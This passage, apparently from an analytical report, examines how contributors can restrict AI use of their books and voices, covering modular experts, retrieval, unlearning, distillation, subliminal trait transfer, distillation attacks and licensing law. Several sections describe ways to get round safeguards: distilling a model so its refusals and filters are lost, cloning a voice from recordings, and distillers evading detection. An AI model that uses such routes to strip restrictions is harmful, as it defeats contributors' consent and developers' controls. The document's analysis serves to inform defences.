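Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. In a smaller version with three data owners, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, moderately below the 51.5 of a model trained on all the data together with about twice the computing power. A model trained on all the data together with the same computing power as FlexOlmo scored 46.3.

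Complete removal is guaranteed only if an optional step is skipped. Shi and colleagues can improve the router by tuning it on public documents that resemble each owner's data. They choose these documents with a classifier trained on the private data, which could leave a faint trace in other owners' router rows after one owner leaves. Skipping this step lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, so a contributor can have the strict guarantee with little loss in performance.

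The router has two other weaknesses. Each owner trains its row only against the public expert, and *DistMoE* (2026) argues that this makes different owners' scores hard to compare. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that sharing a row based on the average of an owner's documents reveals that average.

FlexOlmo suits a hospital or a large publisher better than a single author. Each expert has more than four billion weights, and the researchers trained each one on 50 billion tokens. A dozen novels contain roughly 1.4 million tokens. The novelist would probably have to share an expert with her publisher's other authors, and the publisher would have to retrain it if she withdrew. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of the full experts with much smaller ones, which may make it easier to give individual contributors their own.

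### Extracting data from an expert

An owner who keeps its documents private still gives away weights trained on them. Shi and colleagues tested whether someone could recover the documents from these weights. For each of 10,000 documents from the maths data, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

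The public model had never seen the maths data, but 0.1 percent of the documents could still be extracted from it, probably because some openings have only one likely continuation. The rate was 1.6 percent for a separate model trained directly on the maths data and 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with its maths expert. About 70 of the 10,000 documents could therefore be extracted from FlexOlmo, compared with 10 from the public model.

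This rate is low, and the researchers expect it to be even lower for the other experts, because they trained the maths expert on its data three times. But the test would miss a continuation that copied 60 words exactly and then differed from the original, which would break the novelist's rule. The test also did not include fine-tuning, which has made other models reproduce memorised books. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that adds noise and limits how much any one document can change the weights.

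### Consulting data only at run time

A developer can also keep the contributor's material out of the model's weights and store it in a database. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval. To withdraw a book, the operator deletes it from the database, and the system answers the next question without it.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, wants to build on this to give contributors attribution-based control (*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, 2025). Users would choose which sources an answer draws on, and contributors would decide which answers their data supports. OpenMined argues that ordinary training prevents this because it adds the influence of many sources together, and the number 7 alone doesn't show whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. It proposes keeping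 source-specific knowledge on servers that the contributors control and having the model query them over a network.

OpenMined says the proposal depends on three assumptions that still need testing:

- A model can separate common knowledge, such as grammar, from knowledge that belongs to particular sources.
- It can divide the source-specific knowledge further, by source.
- It can combine the separate parts efficiently when it answers.

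FlexOlmo supports the second and third assumptions for seven large collections, but not for thousands of individual contributors. The first is more doubtful. OpenMined suggests using differential privacy to filter out whatever only a few sources contain, so that the shared model learns only what many sources share. This can reduce accuracy, which fell from 98.3 to 90 percent in one early experiment on recognising handwritten digits. The filter could also fail to remove a famous passage, such as the opening of the novelist's best-known book, if thousands of websites quote it.

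Retrieval makes a book easy to withdraw but also easy to copy from, because the model receives the exact text. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can use a supplied passage even if it has never learned the subject. The novelist's server would therefore have to limit what it sends. It could answer questions about the plot with summaries, send at most 40 consecutive words at a time, and track the total sent to each customer. These limits would hold however anyone fine-tuned the model, because the model would never receive the rest of the book.

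### When a separate part leaves the server

All these methods let a developer remove a contributor's material from its own system, but not from copies it has already released. Someone who downloaded FlexOlmo with the publisher's expert can keep using that expert after the publisher leaves. A developer that expects withdrawals should release only the shared model and keep the removable parts on a server.

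An adapter can also stop being separate if a developer merges it into the model. Developers often do this to make the model run faster, adding the adapter's numbers to the main weights and saving the result as a single file. Deleting the adapter leaves that merged file unchanged. A developer that still has the adapter can subtract its numbers, but this no longer cleanly removes its effect once someone has fine-tuned the merged model. The contract should either forbid merging or require a list of every merged copy.

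Removing a module also doesn't control what it produces while it is in use. A publisher's expert can reproduce a page of the novelist's book until the operator switches it off. Separation can enforce a contributor's right to withdraw, but enforcing a content restriction still requires a filter or another check.

### The narrator's voice as a separate file

The narrator's company could train its shared speech model entirely on other people's recordings and keep her voice in a small separate file. Depending on the model, this file might be an adapter or a list of numbers that describes how she sounds. The file and the speech model both stay on the company's server. When a customer sends a script, the server checks it against her rules, loads her file, generates the audio and checks that too. The customer receives only the recording.

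If she withdraws, the company deletes the file and its backups, and no customer can generate new speech with it. Finished audiobooks stay on sale, as her contract allows. Her withdrawal does not affect other voices, and the company does not have to retrain anything. The company should also keep recordings of her replica out of the training data for its next shared model, because otherwise her voice could end up in the weights.

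Her ban on slurs still depends on the server's filter, so the company must generate the audio itself. If it sent the file to a game studio, the studio could run it without the filter and keep it after she withdrew. For an offline game, the studio can generate the lines in advance and include the recordings. If the game has to generate new lines during play, it needs a connection to the server, and her voice will stop working in it when she withdraws.

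Keeping a contributor's voice in a separate file doesn't prevent someone from making another such file. Many speech models can clone a voice they were never trained on, so the day after the contributor withdraws, a customer could recreate her voice by uploading a clip from an audiobook she narrated.

On its own server, the company can compare every uploaded sample with the voices of people who have withdrawn and reject close matches. To do this, it would have to keep a numerical description of her voice, so she would need to exempt that description from her rule that the company delete everything. If the company releases the shared model, it can leave out the component that turns a recording into a voice file, so that users can choose only from the voices supplied. This would stop casual copying, but a skilled developer could train a replacement for the missing component or use a different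 speech model.

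## What distillation passes on

A company can keep the narrator's voice file and its filter on its own server, but it has to send customers the recordings they paid for. Someone can then use those recordings for distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student often doesn't inherit the teacher's restrictions, but a developer can also use distillation to make a restriction harder to undo.

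### Matching probabilities or copying text

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. At each position in a text, training minimises

L = Σ P_T(w) × ln[P_T(w) / P_S(w)]

P_T(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, P_S(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every word. The loss is zero when the two models give every word the same probability.

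Suppose the text so far is "She closed the" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| window | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| book | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With a step size of 1, each word's score changes by the difference between the two models' probabilities. The score for "door" rises by 0.3, and the scores for "window" and "book" fall by 0.1 and 0.2. The loss falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

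In the other form, the student trains on text the teacher generated. If the teacher generated "window", the loss is −ln P_S(window), and training on it makes the student more likely to produce "window" even though the teacher gives "door" a higher probability. Over many examples the student still approaches the teacher's probabilities, but it needs more data. For example, there is a 35 percent chance that "book" never appears in ten samples.

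A developer can read its own model's probabilities, and anyone can read those of an open-weight model they have downloaded. Hosted services usually return only finished text or audio, so outsiders have to train on that output. For a voice, they would train on scripts paired with the recordings the teacher made from them.

### What the student does not get

The student learns a refusal only if its training data includes prompts that provoke one. Suppose someone collects 100,000 answers from a writing assistant, all about plot outlines and dialogue. The data then contains no refusals to reproduce the novelist's text. A student that starts with random weights couldn't reproduce her text anyway. But most people start from an existing model, which may have memorised a pirated copy, in which case the student could reproduce her text without having learned the teacher's refusal.

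Distillation also doesn't copy the teacher's output filter. Any answers the filter blocked are missing from the training data, and the student doesn't learn to refuse from missing answers. The outputs don't contain the licence either, and whether its terms bind the student's owner is a legal question.

An instruction placed ahead of each request can carry over to the student if it visibly changes the teacher's answers. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) used distillation to move such an instruction into a model's weights. The teacher was a language model told to act as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student started as the same model without the instruction and learned to match the teacher's scores for its most likely next words. The training data included 100 questions about the books but no passages from them. In one example, words like "Unfortunately" replaced words from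 the books among the ten most likely first words of the answer.

An operator could redeploy this student without the instruction. But the student started with all the weights of a model that had learned the content of the books, which makes the lost content easier to restore.

### Distilling an unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the student's starting weights matter. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, intending to remove the Korean, and another on arithmetic, intending to remove multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained models of the same design from scratch without the unwanted material.

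They first used these filtered models as teachers. One student started with the weights of the model that knew Korean, and another started with random weights. Both learned to match the filtered teacher almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English, so testing their outputs at this stage could hardly have distinguished them. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using ten different step sizes. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the filtered teacher.

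A developer that needs unlearning doesn't normally have a filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had unlearned the material by one of three methods: gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words. The maximum-entropy teacher's typical probability for the correct Korean token fell from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 240,000, while its English barely changed. In arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 86.8 to 1.3 percent on multiplication and division, and from 87.5 to 79.5 percent on addition and subtraction.

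The researchers distilled each teacher into a student that started from random weights, using the original training text. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher had also lost much of its ability to add and subtract.

This probably works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and the teacher's remaining weights for processing Korean no longer affect them. Nothing in the outputs would therefore lead the student to recreate those weights. The developer also has much less to label, since unlearning used labels for less than 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering would have required checking all of it.

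The drawback is cost, because each student needed as many training steps as the original model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. It replaces each weight with

(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

where α sets how much damage to do and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before UNDO adds the noise. Distillation then continues until the model has regained at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the abilities it should keep, or has gone through all the training text once.

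More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. The researchers scored resistance to relearning from 0, no better than unlearning alone, to 1, as good as training on filtered data. For example, if an unlearned model gets 80 percent of multiplications right after fine-tuning, a filtered model 20 percent and an UNDO model 35 percent, UNDO scores 0.75 because it has closed 45 of the 60 points between the unlearned and filtered models. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with computation, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtered training with 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

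The results were weaker on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model with two billion weights. UNDO still slowed relearning, but scores on general knowledge fell by about 5 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, using text equal to only 0.015 percent of the model's original training data.

None of these tasks involved memorised prose. Korean also made up half of one model's training data, whereas the novelist's books would be a tiny fraction of the data. Still, developers often distil a large model into a smaller one to save money, so the novelist could ask them to unlearn her text first and to start the smaller model with random weights.

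A teacher that only refuses requests to reproduce her novel could still pass it on to a student. Suppose the distillation text includes a pirated page of the novel, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The teacher receives no request that it could refuse. It only predicts the words on the page, and if it has memorised them, its probabilities pass them on to the student. The maximum-entropy teacher would avoid this by giving the novel's next word almost no probability.

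### Why it matters who runs the distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the teacher's outputs, so it picks up what appears in them and tends to lose what doesn't. This helps the novelist if the developer has unlearned her text, because any traces left in the teacher are then kept out of its outputs. It works against the narrator, because her replica uses her voice in every recording but refuses only when a script contains a forbidden word.

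Someone who wants an unrestricted copy of her voice can choose scripts that never trigger a refusal and start from a speech model that can already pronounce slurs. A company that wants to preserve the restriction, for instance in a smaller replica for phones, has to include scripts with words from her list so that the student also learns to leave them out. Even then, the student's refusal is only trained in, and later fine-tuning could weaken it.

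### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student sometimes picks up a trait that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student made from the same original model and fine-tuned only on those numbers also named owls as its favourite animal. This did not happen when teacher and student came from different original models.

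Their explanation is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. If a student starts with nearly the same weights as the teacher, training it to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so the student acquires the trait too.

Later tests gave conflicting results about when this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only in students trained with LoRA adapters, and not after full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the standing instructions used in its training, but in 12.9 percent when tested with none.

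*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher can pass on a preference without the student using an adapter. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a student with the smallest possible adapter. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples. Feng and colleagues used the same standing instructions in training and testing, so their results do not show how much the effect depends on context.

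A preference can also pass between models that don't share an origin, though the effect is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's favored animal, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, this was true of only 19 percent, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

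Students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage when they matched the teacher's probabilities instead of training on numbers the teacher generated. Part of the signal was visible in those probabilities, because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability even in text that didn't mention animals. The effect shrank sharply when Tang and colleagues left those names out of the loss.

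Most of this work concerns simple preferences, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a conditional rule, which is the form the narrator's ban takes. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences. The teachers answered in French for 95.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name. The students did so for 23.5 percent and never answered in French otherwise. Training on the generated numbers alone used 50 times as many sequences and reached 17 percent at best.

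A refusal might pass to a student in the same way, but a contributor couldn't rely on a rule that works less than a quarter of the time. An unwanted tendency might also pass to a student even if the developer has screened the training data for forbidden words. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find such traits without knowing what they are, by looking for a change in the student's weights that recurs across datasets.

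This effect probably poses less risk to the novelist. In these experiments, researchers did not try to pass on a memorised passage. In their hardest test, Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on the ability to predict the outputs of a random network with 420 weights. A student trained on generated text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their values. A 90,000-word novel contains far more information than that network.

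### Unauthorised distillation in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

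In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, a volume that could pass for an ordinary customer's when an account is viewed alone.

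Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument fits how distillation works, because someone who wants a model's programming skills has no reason to collect its refusals as training data.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), recommended defences in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They advise AI companies to:

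- look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows
- subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less
- share information with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign may be visible only when they combine their records

The agencies also say that distillers respond by spreading requests over many providers, switching automatically when one blocks them, and checking the quality of the answers to detect tampering. Altered answers would also harm any legitimate customer the company wrongly suspected. A company can withhold its model's probabilities too, which makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

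These defences are designed to catch people who copy a large part of a model's abilities, and are much less likely to detect someone who copies only a single voice.

### From a licensed replica to an unlicensed one

A 90,000-word audiobook lasts about ten hours at 150 words a minute. A publisher that orders one from the narrator's replica receives ten hours of clear speech and already has the matching script, which is all it needs to train another voice model. The request looks like an ordinary order to the service. A listener who buys the finished audiobook could also clone the voice from a few seconds of the recording.

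Even if the original service blocked every slur, so that none of the ten hours contains one, the new replica can still pronounce slurs from their spelling. The original company can no longer check or log what the voice is used to say.

If the narrator has already published many audiobooks, those recordings could be used to copy her voice, so the licensed replica adds little risk. The replica matters more for a person with few public recordings, because it may become the main source of audio for a copy. It can also supply material the person never recorded, such as shouting or whispering, if customers can order it.

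The service can slow copying through its own site by keeping free previews short, limiting how much a new customer can download, and questioning customers who order thousands of short, unrelated sentences, which are more useful for training than for a book. Altering the audio for suspected copiers is harder to justify than altering a chatbot's answers, because a flaw in the voice would spoil a legitimate customer's audiobook.

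These measures don't apply to audio that a customer has already published. The narrator's contract can forbid training on the replica's recordings, and the company can add a watermark to help trace copies. Finished audiobooks stay on sale even if she withdraws, so anyone who buys one can still use it to train a new replica.

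## Binding later users by licence and contract

A contract that forbids training on the narrator's recordings binds the company that signed it but not someone who buys one of her audiobooks, because contracts create duties only for those who agree to them. The restrictions reach later users only if each company makes the next one accept them. This can work between companies that know each other. Against strangers, a contributor needs rights that don't depend on anyone's agreement, such as copyright, and those cover only part of what she wants.

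### Who has a contract with whom

Suppose the company that made the narrator's replica licenses the replica's weights to a game studio. The studio fine-tunes the replica and uploads the new version to a model-sharing site. An app developer downloads it and builds a voice app, and a political campaign uses the app to make an advertisement.

| Parties | Usual agreement | Is the narrator a party? |
|---|---|---|
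| Narrator and company | Voice licence | Yes |
| Company and game studio | Model licence | No |
| Studio and model-sharing site | The site's terms of service | No |
| Studio and app developer | Whatever licence the studio attached to its upload | No |
| App developer and campaign | The app's terms of use | No |

Even if the app's terms forbid political advertising, the narrator can't normally sue the campaign for breaking them. The app developer could, but it may prefer to keep a paying customer. She can sue her own company only if it broke its promise to her, for instance by licensing the replica to the studio without her rules.

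A contract can solve part of this problem by naming the data contributor as someone who may enforce it. English and US law both let an outsider enforce a contract that clearly gives them that right. But every later contract has to name the contributor too. If one leaves her out, she has no direct claim against the user who signs it or anyone further down the chain.

The restriction also has to be in a document with legal force. Developers often publish a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences generally don't refer to them. If the studio writes "please do not use this voice for politics" in the model card but attaches a licence that allows everything, the app developer has not agreed to the restriction.

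### How a flow-down clause works

A flow-down clause requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. The best-known licences with such a clause are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use, change and share a model for free, provided they avoid a list of forbidden uses.

BigScience, an international research group, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a RAIL licence, which includes a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who shares the model, or a derivative of it, must include those restrictions as an enforceable term in their own licence and tell recipients about them. The same duty applies to a company that hosts the model and sells access to it.

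The BLOOM licence counts a student model as a derivative if someone trains it on BLOOM's outputs to make it perform similarly. As written, the restrictions therefore survive distillation as well as fine-tuning. But the licensor claims no rights in the outputs themselves, and a person who finds them online may never have seen the licence. This gap matters most for voices, because someone can clone a voice from a published clip.

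Meta's Llama 3 licence uses a simpler method. Anyone who redistributes the model must include a copy of the licence, which requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The next recipient gets Meta's own document rather than the previous developer's rewrite, so the wording is less likely to change.

Both methods resemble Creative Commons' ShareAlike licences for texts and images. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, explain why those licences can reach people far down a chain of recipients. The original author automatically offers each new recipient the same licence. A recipient who ignores its conditions has no permission to copy the work, so the author can sue them for copyright infringement even if the two never made an agreement.

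A contributor also has to check which restrictions the developer's licence contains. Klyman counted 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Twenty-six of the policies explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only nine prohibited political content and four prohibited plagiarism. The narrator's company could pass on a standard policy in full without passing on her ban on political advertising, so she needs her own rules attached to the licence.

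When each contributor sets their own rules, the rules accumulate as more people contribute to a model. If a developer merges two replicas, users of the result have to follow both lists of rules. A speech model built from a thousand people's recordings could carry a thousand lists, some of which would conflict or define slurs differently. Keeping each person's voice in a separate file avoids most of these problems, because users then have to follow only the rules for the voice they use.

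### How licences get lost

A flow-down clause works only if every developer passes it on. If each one did so 90 percent of the time, the restriction would survive five generations of derivative models 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). IBM's Granite 3.1 has derivatives five generations removed from it.

Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to loosen with each generation. Henderson and Lemley (2025) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences. Others add a model's outputs to public datasets without saying where they came from.

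Some of this is probably carelessness. A developer who uploads a quantised copy may simply choose a familiar licence. Whether or not the change was deliberate, an app developer who sees a permissive licence has little reason to look for stricter terms three models back. The narrator's company could reduce accidental loss by putting her rules in the same download as the weights and by searching the main sharing sites for copies that lack them.

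### Why model licences may be hard to enforce

A licence may not bind the next user even if it is passed on to them. Henderson and Lemley argue that many restrictions on AI models would fail in a US court, and the first problem they raise is what the developer owns.

An open-source software licence depends on copyright. The programmer owns the copyright in the code, so anyone who copies it needs permission, and the programmer can make that permission conditional. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and a condition on that permission has no effect.

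Henderson and Lemley think model weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright in most cases. US copyright protects what a human author creates. A developer picks the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to prompting, which the US Copyright Office likens to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes methods and processes, and weights are largely functional.

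Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, even though it protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no human wrote directly. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such original. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, because developers mostly gather that data automatically and don't own it.

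Without copyright, the company that developed the model has to rely on contract law, which binds only the parties to an agreement. If the studio breaks its agreement and uploads the replica, the company can sue the studio, but it has no contract with the app developer who downloads the replica. Winning may not help much if the studio is small and the damage is hard to value.

US copyright law can also override contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, a doctrine called preemption. This could affect the two contributors differently. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to survive more often than bans on competition, because bans on harmful uses concern how someone uses an output, not just whether they copy it. They see strong reasons to enforce terms against deceiving people or influencing elections, and the narrator's rule on political advertising is close to such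 terms.

The novelist's rule is more open to challenge because it is about copying. Midjourney, an image-generator company, once threatened in its terms to recover its costs from users who infringed other people's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think such a contract claim would resemble claims that courts have already rejected. A developer that sued a user for breach of contract for extracting the novelist's chapters could face the same objection. The novelist could still sue for copyright infringement.

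Other laws add little. US anti-hacking law punishes people who enter parts of a computer system they have no right to enter. Someone who deletes a filter or fine-tunes away a refusal in weights they already have does not enter anything. Another US law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office said in 2024 that fine-tuning a model in ways that avoid its safeguards does not break such a lock.

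As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. Developers have reasons not to sue. Many collected their own training data from websites whose terms forbade it, and a ruling on preemption could damage their position in other cases.

### What supports the licences

These arguments are strongest against a stranger who downloads a public model and weaker against a customer who signed an agreement. Some US courts generally enforce contracts that restrict what people do with uncopyrightable material, and Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts might treat a traditional signed contract more favourably than terms a company merely posts. The narrator's company should therefore give the replica only to named customers who sign a contract.

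A developer can also try to bind every downloader by contract. Under Llama 3's licence, anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the model, agrees to its terms. A sharing site can require each user to accept the terms before downloading. This gives the developer a contract with each person who downloads from the official page, but not with those who get the file from somebody else. Courts have sometimes enforced terms that are passed on with software and shown to each new user, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps when the developer owns no rights in what it passed on.

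Terms can also change behaviour without a lawsuit. A large company buying the game studio will check its licences, and an unlicensed voice could lower the price or stop the sale. A sharing site can remove an upload that breaks its own rules, however a court would rule on copyright in weights. Klyman finds that acceptable use policies significantly affect the market, although developers rarely say how they enforce them.

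Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private terms can suppress research and competition. That worry applies less to the narrator, who isn't trying to stop anyone from building a rival speech model. A general law could ban fraudulent voice cloning, but it is unlikely to include her list of words.

### The Replica Studios agreement

The Australian company Replica Studios made synthetic voices for games, films and online courses. In January 2024, the company and SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement that let performers license replicas of their voices for video games. The agreement covered most of the stages at which a restriction can be lost.

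The agreement required a performer's consent to uses of her replica and let her opt out of its continued use in new works. Requiring the narrator's consent for each new work is safer for her than a single broad permission. A studio that bought her voice for one game would have no right to use it in a sequel without new consent, even if it still had the file.

Replica was also bound by a flow-down clause, which required it to pass protective terms on to its customers. Companies that license voices can do this more easily than developers of open-weight models, because they know who their customers are and can refuse to supply any customer that won't sign.

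Other terms dealt with deletion, the transfer of Replica's duties to another company, and how long Replica could use recordings for training. The time limit is useful because deleting recordings doesn't undo the training of a shared speech model that has already used them. But the limit doesn't determine how long a company can keep the resulting model. The narrator would need a separate rule for models already trained, such as requiring the company to retire them or apply voice unlearning before the next release.

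The agreement also had rules on storing replicas securely. SAG-AFTRA's main film and television agreement had none, according to the union's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), which instead referred members to state laws on storing personal information. Storage rules help protect against theft of the file, which flow-down clauses can't handle because a thief never agrees to any terms.

### What happened when Replica closed

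Replica shut down on June 30, 2025, less than 18 months after the agreement. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reported that the company had struggled to raise money and could not become profitable. The company told users to download their data before the closing date and offered refunds for recent purchases. It was looking for a buyer but had announced no long-term plan for the service, so the future of its technology was uncertain.

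When a hosted voice service closes, customers can't generate new speech but keep their old recordings, much as Sora's users kept their videos. The company also stops answering complaints, and the contributor may have nobody left to sue if a customer uses an old recording in breach of her rules.

The main risk is a sale of the voice files. They may be among a failing company's few remaining assets, and the buyer may have no interest in the promises that came with them. For film and television, SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin says that a buyer can't separate the assets from the obligations attached to them and would need the performer's consent for any future use of her replica.

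This is persuasive where the contract grants consent one project at a time. A buyer gets the file but no permission to use it, and the performer doesn't have to do anything. A promise to delete the file is weaker, because somebody at a company with no money has to carry it out. The union says it would pursue grievances against anyone who used a replica without consent. Grievances work best against companies that have signed the union's agreements, and the union names publicity law as an additional protection against others.

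Weights.gg, a voice-cloning platform, discontinued its services on April 1, 2026. Within weeks OpenAI had acquired it, and *OpenAI Quietly Acquires Voice Cloning Startup Weights.gg* reports that the deal included its intellectual property and small team. People whose voices are in such a company's files can't count on learning whether the files were part of the sale unless a contract requires notice.

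When she signs the contract, the narrator can prepare for the possibility that the company closes. Her permission could end automatically if the company becomes insolvent or stops operating. The company could encrypt her voice file and leave the key with a lawyer or her union, who would stop supplying it if the company failed. She could also require notice before any sale, while the company still has employees who can delete the file and confirm that they did.

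### Rights that reach strangers

A contributor's own legal rights don't depend on a chain of agreements. They differ in what they cover, and none exactly matches a typical content restriction.

| Right | What it can stop a stranger from doing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying a substantial part of the novelist's book | Facts, plots and style; the sound of the narrator's voice |
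| Publicity and replica laws | Using the narrator's identity without permission, especially in advertising | Countries and states without such a law; many news and satirical uses |
| Data protection | Keeping or using recordings or a voice file that identify her, without a legal basis | Purely private use; holders outside the law's reach |

Copyright fits the novelist's restriction well. If a model reproduces a page of her book, that page is a copy, whoever runs the model. But copyright doesn't stop everyone from training on her books. EU law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the author has not reserved her rights. Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that, where such an exception applies, a developer can train without accepting the author's conditions. They recommend that authors who want to set conditions first reserve their rights, then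 offer a licence to developers who accept those conditions. They also find that the exceptions do not cover the model's output, so the novelist could still object to a copied chapter.

The wording of her licence also affects which claims she can bring. In US law, breaking a promise in a copyright licence usually leads only to a contract claim, while breaking a condition can make the copying itself an infringement. "The developer may train on the books and will prevent verbatim output" sounds like a promise. "The developer may train on the books only if the model does not reproduce them" is closer to a condition and gives her a stronger claim.

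Copyright protects the narrator much less. A publisher often owns the copyright in her recordings, and in US law that copyright doesn't cover a new recording that merely imitates the old one. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, suits her better. Henderson and Lemley discuss a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in its advertising, named them, and sold the shirts they wore in the photograph. A US appeals court distinguished this from merely republishing the photograph, so copyright law did not override the surfers' claims. A political campaign that makes the narrator seem to endorse its candidate also does more than copy a recording.

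Some US states have laws specifically about replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, image and voice, including simulations of the voice. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. This provision could apply to someone who uploads a clone of the narrator's voice, even if somebody else makes the recordings. It would be much harder to apply to a general speech model that can imitate anyone from a short sample.

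A California law in force since January 2025 makes a clause allowing a digital replica of a performer unenforceable if the replica would replace work the performer could have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law may free a performer from a vague clause in her contract with a company, but it doesn't bind someone outside the contract who has her voice file.

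In the EU and the UK, data-protection law gives the narrator a way to enforce withdrawal, because a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. If a company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it and usually require the company to delete the data. The company must also notify others to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the law itself requires part of the flow-down. Such a request clearly covers a separate voice file labelled with her name, but it is much harder to show that the shared weights of a large speech model contain her data.

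None of these rights includes her list of slurs. If an authorised customer makes her replica say one in an audiobook, publicity law may help her only if her permission excluded that word, so the contract has to include the list as a limit on her consent. If a stranger cloned her voice without permission, she doesn't need the list, because she can object to the use of her voice itself.

### Whether weights can be an infringing copy

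A novelist can object when a model outputs a chapter of her book. Her claim would be stronger if the weights themselves counted as a copy of the book, because anyone who copied or distributed them would then need her permission, even if their users never asked for the chapter. Courts in Munich and London disagree about whether weights count as a copy.

The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI's models contained memorised lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates music.

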